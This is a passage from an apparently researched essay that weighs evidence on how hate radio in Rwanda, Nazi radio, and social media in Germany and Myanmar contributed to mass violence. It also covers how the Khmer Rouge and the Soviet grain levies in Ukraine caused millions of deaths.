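| | Militia violence | Individual violence | All violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions in the whole country | 77,000 | 432,000 | 509,000 |
| Increase for one standard deviation more radio coverage in the village | 13–14% | 10–11% | 12–13% |
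| Share attributed to RTLM, including effects from nearby villages | 29.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% |

In all, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 prosecuted people to RTLM. The direct effects on militia and individual violence are too close to tell apart statistically. The militia share in the last row is much higher because militia violence also rose with reception in neighbouring villages. Militia prosecutions were about 48 per cent higher when the share of people within 10 kilometres who could receive RTLM was one standard deviation higher. Reception further away made no difference, and reception in neighbouring villages had no such effect on individual violence. Of the roughly 22,000 militia prosecutions he attributes to RTLM, about 16,000 came from reception in neighbouring villages and 6,000 from reception in the village itself.

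Yanagizawa-Drott's explanation is that the station won over a limited number of local leaders and militiamen, who then drew in others across the hills. This fits what perpetrators told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld about enthusiastic reinforcements who came from surrounding areas and pressed the locals to work harder. Danning suggests another possibility, which is that because gacaca courts tried people where the crime took place, a militiaman who heard the radio at home and killed in the next village would be counted there. The radio would then have spread violence without drawing in anyone new.

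The size of this neighbourhood effect is also very uncertain, and most of the militia figure depends on it. The lower end of Yanagizawa-Drott's 95 per cent confidence interval is about a quarter of his main estimate.

The claim that RTLM had some effect has better support. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which had broadcast much less extreme material, made no difference to violence, so access to a radio signal was not enough. Yanagizawa-Drott also checked his results against a survey from 1999 and 2000, in case the courts had been more active in some places. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, mainly sons, but only in households that had lived in the village during the genocide. The killers targeted men and boys more than women and girls, so we would expect this pattern if RTLM had increased the killing.

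The station's effect on violence was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks this is because people who could read had access to newspapers with views different from RTLM's. The effect on individual violence was also weaker where Tutsi made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed riskier.

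### Fifty-one thousand out of how many?

The figure of 51,000 perpetrators is a tenth of about 509,000 prosecutions, not of Straus's total of 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators. If RTLM was responsible for the same share of Straus's total, it added between 17,000 and 21,000 people. The same share of the roughly 230,000 people whom gacaca courts found guilty of violence would be about 23,000.

Yanagizawa-Drott treats the number of people prosecuted as the number who took part, although courts acquitted some defendants and tried others more than once. His percentage is therefore more useful than his headcount, but it is right only if the courts prosecuted about the same proportion of perpetrators in places with good radio reception as in places with bad reception.

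He also estimates that RTLM caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths, assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions. He calls this assumption speculative. The estimate may be too low, since the broadcasts had their largest effect on militias, whose members probably killed more people each.

The tenth attributed to RTLM may overlap with the 83 per cent of deaths for which Rogall holds soldiers and militiamen directly or indirectly responsible. Some of those militiamen may have joined because of the radio, so adding the two shares could count the same deaths twice.

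### What the perpetrators said about the radio

Straus first published his case against "radio machete" in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). He asked who could hear RTLM, whether the violence followed the broadcasts, and what perpetrators said about them.

Many Rwandans could not hear the radio station RTLM at home. Straus cites United Nations figures that fewer than one in ten Rwandans owned a radio, though he notes that people may have listened together. A Rwandan technician told the international tribunal that RTLM had a 100-watt transmitter in Kigali and a weaker one on Mount Muhe. Yanagizawa-Drott, using specifications from the government's broadcasting agency, puts the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts, so the station probably reached further than Straus supposed. But even on Yanagizawa-Drott's map, only about a fifth of a village had reception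 on average, while the genocide took place almost everywhere the government was in control.

The timing doesn't suggest that RTLM set off the violence either. Killing began within hours in some regions and more than two weeks later in others. Straus compared the starting dates in about two thirds of the communes with four possible maps of RTLM's range, and no map clearly matched the dates. If the technician was right about the range, killing started as early in many places without reception as in places with it. However, Danning cites an earlier study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm in which killing started sooner in communes with more RTLM coverage.

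The most violent broadcasts also seem to have come late. Most Tutsi victims had died by the middle of May, but most of the inflammatory broadcasts that the tribunal cited date from 13 May or later. Straus counted hostile words and calls to fight in the tribunal's transcripts of 34 broadcasts, and found more of them after the first month than during it. This evidence is weak because only four of the transcripts come from that month. Straus acknowledges that RTLM may have broadcast much worse material in April that nobody recorded or kept.

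RTLM passed on instructions, but apparently not often enough to explain much of the killing. The tribunal's judgment lists about ten cases in which the station named a person or place and an attack followed, mostly around Kigali. Straus says that even two hundred such cases would be a small fraction of all the attacks.

Straus's most direct evidence comes from his interviews with prisoners. He asked whether the radio had led them to take part in the attacks, and about 85 per cent of the 176 who answered said no. Nobody named radio as the main reason he had joined or the main reason the genocide had happened. The prisoners described local leaders and violent young men who went from house to house or recruited people at markets, bars and meetings. Some thought the broadcasts were meant for the authorities, not for people like themselves.

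Few killers said that the radio incited them, which is striking because those who wanted to shift the blame had a reason to say so. But "the authorities told me to" may have seemed a better excuse, and many prisoners gave it. Asking killers whether the radio incited them also misses indirect effects. If a militia leader heard RTLM and then knocked on a neighbour's door to recruit him, the neighbour could honestly say that the radio had nothing to do with it.

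The 15 per cent who said that radio had led them to take part were more likely to have been leaders and to have committed more violence. Straus can't tell whether the broadcasts made these men more violent or whether the most violent men were the ones who enjoyed RTLM. He accepts that the station encouraged some hard-liners and strengthened their position against moderates, and he calls its effect on the genocide "marginal but real".

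This finding is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than the titles of the two papers suggest. Both studies reject the idea that most killers acted on what they had heard on the radio, and find the strongest signs of its influence among the militias and local leaders who did most to organise the violence.

### Reception is not listening

Danning's main objection is that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM, not whether they heard it. Research from Zambia and Kenya describes men carrying radios to the fields and groups listening at bars, markets and bus stops. Rwandans seem to have had similar habits. One militia member used to sit on the roof of his shop in the mornings with a radio to his ear, then climb down and tell people what he had heard. By Yanagizawa-Drott's measure, his village might still have had almost no reception.

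Rwandans also farmed on slopes, where the signal was better than in the valleys. In the 1991 census 34 per cent of households owned a radio, but Yanagizawa-Drott's data imply that only about 20 per cent of the population had reception. Danning takes this gap as a sign that the map misses some listeners.

The differences in coverage were also fairly small. In the median village only 10 per cent of the area had reception, and more than a fifth of villages had none. (Danning calls these units cells, but their average population of 4,850 is that of a sector.) Only 104 of the 1,065 villages had reception in at least half their area. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that full coverage raised participation by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage, but a difference in coverage that large was very rare.

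But if people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, villages with good and poor reception differed less in what they heard than the map implies, and comparing them would usually understate RTLM's influence. Danning's objection would undermine the finding only if the map's errors were related to violence for some other reason. He suggests that the errors might be systematic because terrain affected both the signal and where families built their houses, but he does not show that this produced a false result.

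His other test was to see whether reception helped to predict violence in villages that the model had not yet seen:

1. He divided the villages at random into four groups, fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three of them, and used it to predict prosecutions in the fourth.
2. He did this for each group in turn, and repeated the whole procedure with a hundred different random divisions.
3. He measured how often the model could pick out the more violent of two villages. Pure guessing would be right half the time.
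4. He then removed radio reception from the model and did it all again.

The model was right 64.4 per cent of the time for all violence with reception included, and 64.5 per cent without it. For militia violence the figure was 63.7 per cent either way. For individual violence, including reception raised it from 63.5 to 64.1 per cent, which could easily be chance.

Reception was therefore practically useless for predicting which villages would be most violent. This is weaker evidence against an estimate of 12 or 13 per cent than it would be against a claim that RTLM explained most of the differences between villages. Villages differed enormously for other reasons, so an effect of that size would seldom change which of two villages was more violent. Danning himself notes that prediction and causation are different. His test also seems to have covered only reception within each village, but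 Yanagizawa-Drott attributes most of RTLM's effect on militia violence to reception nearby.

Danning adds that Nyseth Brehm later analysed the same radio data by commune and found no significant link with the level of killing. But comparing communes loses the main advantage of the original design, which was that it compared neighbouring villages separated by a hill.

Despite these objections, it is still likely that RTLM increased participation, mainly through people already close to the violence, and that most of the genocide would have happened without it. The figure of one tenth is much less certain. The true share could plausibly be half or twice that, because the estimate for individual violence is only weakly significant and the one for neighbouring villages is very imprecise.

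RTLM had a material bottleneck because it depended on two transmitters. Dallaire urged other countries to jam its signal. The US Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about $4 million, and American officials decided against it. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, silencing the station would have reduced participation by about a tenth, provided the organisers did not find a substitute. That would have been well worth $4 million, but the army, the militias and the local officials would have remained.

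### Nazi radio and its listeners

German radio in the 1920s and 1930s is a good comparison because the same transmitters carried opposite messages within a few years. Until 1929 the programmes were mostly cultural and educational. The democratic government then added political news that favoured it and kept the Nazis off the air. The Nazis took control of the radio when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

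In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) estimated radio signal strength and compared how places with stronger and weaker signals voted. They calculate that without pro-government radio news, the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi radio, the party won 43.9 per cent, and they calculate that it would have won about 41 per cent without radio.

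Adena and colleagues studied how ordinary Germans treated Jews in the later 1930s. They counted the Jews deported from each city up to 1942, many of them because someone had denounced them, and the antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger increased deportations by 21 per cent and letters by 22 per cent.

These averages combine cities where radio had very different effects. Adena and colleagues used massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 as a sign of very old local antisemitism. In cities that had seen such a massacre, the effect of Nazi radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had had a medieval Jewish community but no massacre, a stronger signal *reduced* deportations by 28 per cent and letters by 45 per cent.

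This reversal suggests that the broadcasts did more than tell Germans they could safely denounce their neighbours, since that message alone should not have reduced denunciations in any city. Adena and colleagues conclude that at least part of the effect came from changing people's minds, in both directions. People who knew the claims about Jews were false may have learned from them what sort of government they had, and some may have become more willing to hide its victims.

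Radio had no significant average effect on where Nazis attacked synagogues during the Night of Broken Glass, the violence that the party organised across Germany in November 1938. Adena and colleagues suggest that this was because party members planned and carried out most of the attacks. Men acting under orders did not need a broadcast to persuade them. Propaganda did make a measurable difference to denunciations and letters, which people chose to write.

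None of these outcomes measures how many people radio listeners killed. A denunciation could lead to someone's death, but only because police were ready to act on it and trains and camps were already in place.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees

Radio listeners all hear the same programme, whereas social media users choose much of what they see and can reply to one another. They might therefore persuade each other more effectively, and they can find allies more easily.

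The most detailed evidence comes from Germany during and after the arrival of about a million refugees in 2015 and 2016. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. Two thirds were damage to refugees' homes. Another 534 were assaults and 225 were arson, and most of the rest took place at demonstrations.

Müller and Schwarz counted weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing anti-immigration party, and estimated how many people in each municipality were active on that page. In weeks with many such posts, incidents rose everywhere, but they rose more where the page had more users. They illustrated the size of this difference by comparing two towns that were one standard deviation apart in AfD Facebook users. Between a week with unusually few posts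 and one with unusually many, incidents rose more in the town with more users, and the gap equalled 35 per cent of the average rate of incidents.

To test whether this happened simply because towns with many AfD Facebook users were more hostile to refugees, Müller and Schwarz looked at what happened when people could not get online. The extra increase in towns with many users disappeared during nationwide Facebook outages, and also in towns where the local internet connection had broken down. The AfD's vote share did not explain the pattern, and the results were similar when Müller and Schwarz instead measured Facebook use by counting followers of the Nutella page, who had no particular politics in common.

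Müller and Schwarz say that social media spreads and intensifies hostility that has other causes, and does not cause attacks "out of thin air". In an average week, a municipality had less than a one in a hundred chance of an incident. A 35 per cent increase on so low a rate means more frightened and injured people, but it is far from mobilising a population.

Studies of other countries have found similar effects. In Russia, according to *Social Media and Xenophobia*, social media increased ethnic hate crimes only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes that several people committed together, as we would expect if the platform helped them find one another. In a survey experiment, social media also made young and less educated people more xenophobic, though no more willing to admit it. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, Müller and Schwarz link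 higher Twitter use in American counties to a sizeable rise in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries.

More recent research focuses more on what people post. Casanueva-Artís, Méon and Stephan (2025), in *The age of content*, study the riots that spread across France in 2023 after a policeman killed a teenager. They combine data on 537 protest events and more than 50,000 Instagram interactions, and use earlier comments on footballers' posts to identify which towns already had online ties. Schutte, Karell and Barrett found that online appeals to unity, in terms that fitted the local culture, seemed to reduce violence between communities.

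The same technology can thus increase or reduce violence. Danning's review of research on mobile phones includes studies linking better coverage to more collective violence in Africa, and one linking it to fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq. Phones help attackers organise, but they may also help frightened residents pass information to soldiers.

### Facebook in Myanmar

People who say that social media contributed to mass killing most often cite Myanmar. IGCC's *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* reports that only 0.25 per cent of the country's population used the internet in 2010. By 2016 more than a quarter did, and about 95 per cent of them used Facebook. In 2016 and 2017 the army attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, killing thousands and driving out nearly a million. Hate speech against Muslims was common on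 Facebook at the time, and many outside observers blamed the company.

There were undoubtedly calls for violence. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* describes a surge of calls to annihilate the Rohingya in the years before the worst attacks. People heard them on Facebook, but also in speeches by officers and politicians, in Buddhist temples, on YouTube, and in anonymous messages sent to phones in cafés. Facebook differed from the other channels mainly in being on practically every phone. Because so many sources carried the same message, it is difficult to work out what any one of them added.

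Tähtinen (2021), in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, tried to estimate Facebook's effect on conflict by combining a sudden change in its availability with local differences in mobile phone coverage. On average, access to Facebook appeared to reduce conflict, though it may have made conflict worse where ethnic tension was especially high. In Tähtinen's 2024 version, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the evidence suggested that Facebook made violence connected with the Rohingya crisis slightly more likely.

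The average changed from a reduction to no effect between two versions of the paper, so it does not firmly support any conclusion about the country as a whole. The result for the Rohingya crisis is more believable because it matches what happened in Russia and Nazi Germany, where propaganda did the most harm among people who were already hostile. But Tähtinen calls it only suggestive, and the effect is small.

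A study of this kind also can't settle whether Facebook mattered in other ways. Once a platform is on almost every phone, people in villages with and without coverage may have heard much the same things. Years of hatred online could have made the public more willing to accept the army's campaign without changing where the attacks took place. Danning makes a similar point about Rwanda, where the organisers of the genocide needed most people not to resist, and radio may have helped with that even if it recruited few killers.

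The soldiers who attacked the Rohingya belonged to an army with its own officers, weapons and orders, so they did not need Facebook to know where to go. If Facebook contributed to the killing, it was probably by influencing the climate in which the generals gave those orders, and nobody has yet found a good way to measure that.

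## How did the Khmer Rouge cause the death of a fifth of Cambodia's population?

The Khmer Rouge controlled where Cambodians lived, what work they did and what they ate, so they had less need than Rwanda's organisers to persuade ordinary people to kill. Their rule killed about 1.9 million people between April 1975 and January 1979. Roughly half died violently, and the rest died of hunger, exhaustion or untreated disease.

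### How demographers count the dead

The Khmer Rouge kept no national record of deaths, and Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998. Published estimates therefore range from 741,000 to 3.3 million deaths. The government that replaced the Khmer Rouge produced the highest estimate by adding up reports of deaths from across the country without checking whether several people had reported the same death.

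Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, reconstructed the history of the population instead. His method rests on a simple piece of accounting:

excess deaths = population at the start − population at the end + births + arrivals − departures − deaths expected in normal conditions

Nobody knows any of the terms on the right exactly. Heuveline identified 47 uncertain inputs, such as birth rates, death rates and migration in different years, and gave each a range of plausible values. He then repeated the calculation with values drawn at random from those ranges:

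1. Starting from the 1962 census, he projected the population forward to April 1975 a hundred times.
2. Starting from the 1998 census, he projected it backward to January 1979 a hundred times.
3. He paired every forward result with every backward one, which gave 10,000 possible histories, and worked out the excess deaths in each.

The median was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of everyone at risk, including children born under the regime. In 95 per cent of the histories, the toll was between 1.2 and 2.8 million. The width of that range depends on how uncertain Heuveline judged each input to be, and he accepts that these judgements are partly subjective. He gave the often-quoted range of one to two million a 60 per cent chance of containing the true figure, and the narrower range of 1.5 to 2.25 million a 69 per cent chance.

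These figures cover only the years the Khmer Rouge were in power. Heuveline (2001), in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, cites estimates of up to about 300,000 deaths in the preceding civil war. The highest estimates for the famine that followed the regime's fall are around 500,000 deaths, though other scholars think that figure is far too high.

Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam, demographers working for the tribunal that tried the surviving leaders, reached a similar total. According to the Phnom Penh Post, they estimated that between 1.75 and 2.2 million people died. They relied partly on earlier surveys, so their report is not fully independent confirmation.

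### Violence, hunger and disease

Tabeau and Kheam attributed 800,000 to 1.3 million of the deaths to violence. Heuveline's median estimate of violent deaths is 1.09 million, with a 95 per cent range from 728,000 to 1.46 million. The bottom of that range is above Verpoorten's highest estimate of the number of Tutsi killed in Rwanda, though the killing in Cambodia took nearly four years, compared with a hundred days in Rwanda.

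Since nobody recorded the causes of death, Heuveline inferred them from the age and sex of the dead. Hunger and disease tend to kill the very young and the old. He assumed that they had caused as many of the deaths as the ages and sexes of the dead plausibly allowed, and counted only the rest as violent. More than 80 per cent of the people in this violent group were male. His count of violent deaths may be too low, but it includes people killed in border fighting or by mines as well as those executed. He wrote in 2001 that most analysts put executions at between a third and a half of all excess deaths.

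A survey of Cambodian women in 2000 supports the view that violence was a major cause of death. *The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia* (de Walque, 2004) used 15,557 women's reports of what happened to their brothers and sisters. Of the siblings aged 15 to 34 in 1975, 12 to 14 per cent died in the next five years, compared with about 6 per cent of those aged 5 to 14 and about 10 per cent of the youngest children. Healthy young adults would normally be the most likely to survive a famine. Among adults, men died much more often than women, and urban families lost more members than rural ones. The survey can't give a total death toll because it missed families with no survivors.

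### From 21 delegates to a government

The Khmer Rouge began as a very small group. The tribunal's *Guide to the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia* (ECCC, 2025) describes their rise. In 1960, 21 communists met in Phnom Penh, the capital, and adopted the programme of what became the Communist Party of Kampuchea. In 1968 party fighters attacked police posts in the north-west and took the weapons they found there.

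The Khmer Rouge got their great opportunity in March 1970, when parliament removed the head of state, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, while he was abroad. Sihanouk called on Cambodians to resist the new government, and the communists fought in his name while hiding their own role. Pol Pot, who led the party, edited the references to socialism out of Sihanouk's appeal. By the end of April, 35,000 to 40,000 Vietnamese communist troops had launched offensives in Cambodia and occupied much of the east. American bombing later helped the Khmer Rouge recruit.

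The Khmer Rouge were using food as a weapon before they took Phnom Penh. DeFalco writes in *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* that they cut off the city's domestic rice supply, which left the government almost entirely dependent on American airdrops. They began shelling the city in January 1975 and took it on 17 April.

There is no good figure for the size of the party or its army. The ECCC names nine divisions of the central army, averaging about 5,000 soldiers each, which suggests some 45,000 soldiers, not counting the independent regiments and the village militia. NED, an American foundation that has funded Cambodian researchers, reports that more than 30,000 biographical files on Khmer Rouge officials survive. The two groups may overlap, but together they come to about 1 per cent of the population. Even if the real total was three times as large, about 97 per cent of Cambodians belonged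 to neither group.

### How the party controlled everyone else

The new rulers immediately ordered at least two million people out of Phnom Penh, telling them the evacuation was temporary. Soldiers killed people who refused to go, and others died on the road from illness or from lack of food and water. The party also expelled foreign aid organisations and abolished money. People from the cities therefore arrived in the countryside with no income and few possessions, and depended for food on whoever ran the place the party had sent them to.

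The party's Standing Committee governed the country in practice. Below it were zones, sectors, districts, subdistricts and villages. A party committee ran each one, and the level above usually appointed its secretary. Orders went down this chain one step at a time, and reports came up the same way. Neighbouring sectors did not communicate directly, and only the Standing Committee had a picture of the whole country. A local official who saw people starving would have found it hard to learn whether the same was happening elsewhere.

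Ordinary Cambodians often did not know who governed them. The party did not publicly admit that it existed until September 1977, and its officials, or cadres, spoke only of Angkar, "the Organisation". Militiamen watched the villages for it, and many of them, like many of the soldiers, were teenagers. They needed the authority of the district or sector to arrest anyone, but they watched people even in their homes. Some hid under the huts of newly married couples, whom the party had often paired without their consent, to check that the couples had sex.

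Villages became cooperatives, which owned the land and organised the work. By early 1977 people throughout the country had to eat in communal kitchens. DeFalco describes how cadres confiscated cooking pots and searched houses for hidden rice. They banned private vegetable gardens and forbade people to gather wild food, saying it belonged to the revolution. Cambodia's rivers and lakes had traditionally kept people alive when the rice harvest failed, so these bans did great harm. Limits on travel made it dangerous to look for food in secret.

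The party fed soldiers and party members first. "Base people", who had lived in Khmer Rouge areas during the war, usually did better than "new people" from the areas the government had held. The party regarded new people as likely enemies and gave them the worst food, housing and work. In 1976 it ordered between 500,000 and 800,000 of them to the north-west, where many places had neither the food nor the shelter for them.

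DeFalco tells the story of Sung Phareth, a survivor who was eleven when she went to work on a dam. The dam was important to the party, so her unit received two meals a day, though she was always hungry. At home, her two younger sisters ate soil and died. Cadres took her grandmother's medicines and the family's only pot. An aunt traded the family's last hidden gold for three cans of rice, but the grandmother no longer wanted to live and refused to eat it.

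### Why there was too little rice

Cambodia was already close to famine when the Khmer Rouge took power. The war had killed farmers and draught animals, and according to official figures the rice harvest had fallen by 84 per cent since 1970. Pol Pot and his colleagues planned to pay for the country's development with rice, and ordered farmers to produce three tons per hectare, nearly triple the existing yield. Cambodia had still not reached that level in 2006, after more than a decade of peace.

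The government expected a fixed amount of food from each zone, whatever the harvest, so any shortfall came out of what the villagers ate. It tried to raise production with forced labour. People commonly worked ten to fourteen hours a day, and thousands died building dams and canals, many of which failed because the party rejected trained engineers. The party had also dismantled the health service, so workers weakened by hunger often died of diseases that doctors could have treated.

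Few documents survive, so it is hard to say how much rice left the country. DeFalco thinks the quantities were large, and a former warehouse official testified that none of the rice he handled went back to Cambodians. Two messages from 1977 mention a shipment of 5,000 tons to Madagascar, and officials discussed selling 50,000 tons to North Korea. At the pre-war average of 600 grams per person a day, the two amounts together would have fed about 250,000 people for a year. That could have saved many lives, but exports on this scale would explain only part of a famine that affected nearly the whole civilian population.

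DeFalco puts the number of deaths from the famine, including related disease, at between 500,000 and 1.5 million.

### Did the leaders mean people to starve?

To describe the famine, survivors tend to use *bong-ot*, which means to starve someone or withhold food. They seldom use *turaphik*, the ordinary Khmer word for famine, which suggests drought or flood. The leaders denied responsibility. In his last published interview, in 1997, Pol Pot said there had been rice but Vietnamese agents had kept it from the people. Other leaders blamed bad harvests, foreign interference or local officials. Former local officials reply that the leadership's quotas and its ban on private eating made it impossible to feed everyone, and that they could be killed for disobeying.

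DeFalco accepts that no single document proves the leaders knew their policies were causing famine, but concludes from the evidence as a whole that they knew and kept enforcing those policies. In August 1976 Pol Pot told a meeting that workers in some regions were tired and could not keep up the pace for long. He proposed organising the harvests better but kept the targets. When production fell short, the leadership looked for saboteurs. It is less clear when the leaders understood how bad things were, because officials had good reason to keep quiet when complaining could get them killed.

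The leaders probably did not intend to starve the population as a whole. They needed its labour, and starving people grow less rice. But they could have lowered the quotas, let people fish or accepted more help. The former commerce minister said that Pol Pot turned down Chinese offers of rice and asked Mao for two million hoes, although according to records some Chinese rice arrived in 1975 and 1976.

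The ECCC treated deaths from the conditions in cooperatives and at worksites as murder, under a standard called *dolus eventualis*. A person can be guilty of murder under this standard even if starvation was not his aim, provided he imposed conditions that he knew were likely to kill and accepted that result.

### Prisons and purges

The executions were much more clearly intentional. The party ran more than 200 "security centres", where it held supposed enemies and killed those it considered most serious. The best known is S-21 in Phnom Penh. In its first case, against the prison's chairman, Duch, the tribunal found that staff there had executed at least 12,272 people, according to the ECCC's *Duch's Appeal Verdict*.

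That is only about 1 per cent of Heuveline's median for violent deaths, so nearly all the killing took place elsewhere. The Documentation Center of Cambodia's *Mapping of Cambodia Killing Fields (1975-1979)* lists 19,733 mass graves, each with four or more bodies. The encyclopedia article *Khmer Rouge Prisons and Mass Graves* argues that their even spread across the populated areas is evidence against claims that the leaders were not involved in the killing. Many lower-ranking cadres have also testified that they carried out executions on senior officials' orders.

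The purges spread through forced confessions. After a grenade exploded near the Royal Palace in April 1976, interrogators tortured suspects until they confessed and named others, whom the party then arrested and tortured in turn. The party also purged senior leaders. Of the eight who attended the June 1974 meeting that planned the final assault on Phnom Penh, four had fallen victim to the purges by the end of 1978, including one who killed himself before he was captured.

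Ethnic minorities were in particular danger. Tabeau and Kheam estimated that 18.7 per cent of ethnic Khmer died, compared with 36 per cent of the Cham, a Muslim minority, and nearly all the Vietnamese still in the country. The tribunal found that the Khmer Rouge had committed genocide against both minorities.

### The part ordinary people played

In Rwanda the organisers brought large numbers of civilians into the killing. The Khmer Rouge mobilised far more people, but mainly as forced labourers, who themselves risked starvation or arrest. Soldiers, prison staff and party officials seem to have carried out most of the executions. An indictment in the ECCC's *Treatment of the Cham*, for example, cites evidence that district secretaries joined military units in killing Cham.

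Killers and victims were not always separate groups, since militiamen were often villagers and many cadres later died in the purges. No one can estimate the number of perpetrators as Straus did for Rwanda, because Cambodia held nothing like the gacaca trials and the tribunal convicted only three people. But the Khmer Rouge clearly did not need most Cambodians to want anyone dead, only to work, hand over the harvest and eat what the kitchen gave them. Armed men could enforce all three once people had no other source of food.

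No part of this depended on a rare material. The Khmer Rouge needed rifles, rockets and ammunition to win the war, and some of the exported rice went to pay for arms, but these were ordinary military supplies. They could kill on this scale because they controlled the country's territory and food, which they had won by force before most of the deaths. Another ordinary army, Vietnam's, ended the killing by invading in late December 1978 and capturing Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979.

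Cambodia is therefore strong evidence against the claim that every route to mass death has a material bottleneck. It is weaker evidence against the version of that claim limited to small groups. The 21 communists of 1960 could not have starved a country. When the party did so fifteen years later, it had tens of thousands of soldiers and officials, and a popular prince and a Vietnamese army had helped it in a war it might well have lost.

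## How do governments cause famines that kill millions?

The Khmer Rouge had to win a war before they controlled Cambodia's food. The Soviet and Chinese governments already had that control, and in peacetime they took so much grain from peasants that millions starved. Most scholars think these levies did much to turn poor harvests into the two deadliest famines of the twentieth century. They disagree about whether either government wanted peasants to die.

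### Starving people deliberately, knowingly or by mistake

A government may use hunger as a weapon. *The end of famine?* (de Waal, 2017) describes Nazi Germany's Hunger Plan as a programme to reduce the population of the eastern Soviet Union by 30 million through starvation, and reports that the German army did starve more than 2 million prisoners of war. A government may also cause a famine while pursuing another goal, such as rapid industrial growth, and keep to its policy after learning that people are dying. Or it may cause one through bad policy without understanding what it is doing.

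Marcus (2003) argues in *Famine Crimes in International Law* that officials commit a crime if they starve people on purpose or recklessly continue a policy that they know is starving them. He regards indifference and incompetence as deplorable but usually not criminal. Similarly, "mass killing" arguably includes a famine that a government knowingly continues, since the Cambodian tribunal treated such deaths as murder, but not a famine caused by a blunder, even if it kills more people.

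A famine can begin as a blunder and become something worse. Starvation takes months, and de Waal (2025) points out in *Towards a Social Theory of Genocidal Starvation* that information about it is available during that time. Rulers who began with a mistake therefore have many chances to correct it, and what they knew as the famine went on may matter more than their original intentions.

### How a fixed levy starves the people who grow the food

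Both governments collected grain through procurement, which set a quota for each region. Suppose a region is expected to harvest 100 tons of grain and its people need 60, so the government orders them to deliver the other 40. If they harvest only 85 tons and the quota stays at 40, they keep 45 tons. That is a quarter less than they need, although they grew 25 tons more than they needed.

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) uses a similar example to show why fertile regions can go hungrier than poor ones. The table adds a poorer region where the harvest also falls by 15 per cent.

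| Tons of grain | Fertile region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 100 | 80 |
| What people need | 60 | 60 |
| Fixed levy | 40 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 85 | 68 |
| What people keep | 45 | 48 |
| Shortfall | 25% | 20% |

The fertile region loses more tons of grain, and its people bear the whole loss. Together the two regions harvested 153 tons and needed 120. Levies of 25 and 8 tons would have left everyone with enough, but the government would have had 33 tons for towns, exports and reserves instead of 60.

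People may still survive such a levy if they can move to where there is food, or if somebody learns of the shortage and sends them some. The Soviet and Chinese governments made both very difficult.

### Ukraine in 1932 and 1933

Stalin's government wanted to industrialise quickly and needed grain to feed workers and to pay for imported machinery. From late 1929 it forced peasants to give up their farms and join collective ones. Officials exaggerated the published harvest figures, so *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) reconstructs the true harvests from procurement records that the government had kept secret. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's figures.

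| Ukraine | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest (million tons) | 23.2 | 16.8 | 9.1 |
| Levy (million tons) | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Levy as a share of the harvest | 33% | 43% | 46% |

The levy fell in 1932, but the harvest fell faster. Rural Ukrainians were left with about half a kilogram of grain per person a day, when they would have had about one kilogram without the levy. They needed about 0.78 kilograms, a generous estimate that allows for heavy labour, not just survival. Ukraine had just enough grain to feed its towns as well as its countryside, and the other Soviet republics grew enough for themselves.

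The cause of the harvest failure is less certain. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, blame both bad weather and earlier Soviet policy. But *Stalin's Famine* cites research finding that the weather did not predict the drop in Ukraine's harvest, and that districts with more collective farms had higher mortality than similar districts with fewer.

The Soviet levy was less rigid than the one in the example. Davies and Wheatcroft show that Moscow cut the Ukrainian peasants' quota three times between August 1932 and January 1933, from 5.83 to 3.77 million tons. These cuts were too small to prevent mass starvation, and officials used a great deal of force to collect even the reduced quota. When villages missed their quotas, officials punished them by seizing other food and stopping deliveries of goods. Under a decree of August 1932, people could be shot for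 stealing grain.

In January 1933, when deaths were approaching their peak, the Soviet government closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving. Markevich and colleagues calculate that the aid Ukraine received in 1932 was about 15 grams per person a day. Between February and July 1933, the Soviet leadership released small amounts of food to the countryside in 35 secret decisions. American aid had saved many lives during the famine of 1921–22, when the government accepted it. This time Stalin would not admit that his policies had failed, and he did not try to get grain from abroad.

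The Soviet Union even kept exporting grain, selling 1.8 million tons in the year after the 1932 harvest, down from 4.8 million the year before. At 0.78 kilograms per person per day, the 1.8 million tons would have fed more than 6 million people for a year.

Most estimates of the Soviet death toll lie between 5 and 8 million, though some Russian demographers put it as high as 10.8 million. Estimates for Ukraine range from 2.6 to 3.9 million. The higher figure comes from *Demography of a Man-Made Human Catastrophe* (Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues, 2015), which puts excess deaths between 1932 and 1934 at 16.5 per cent of the rural population and 4 per cent of the urban population. Another 1 to 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan, most of them Kazakhs.

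### Did Soviet policy single out Ukrainians?

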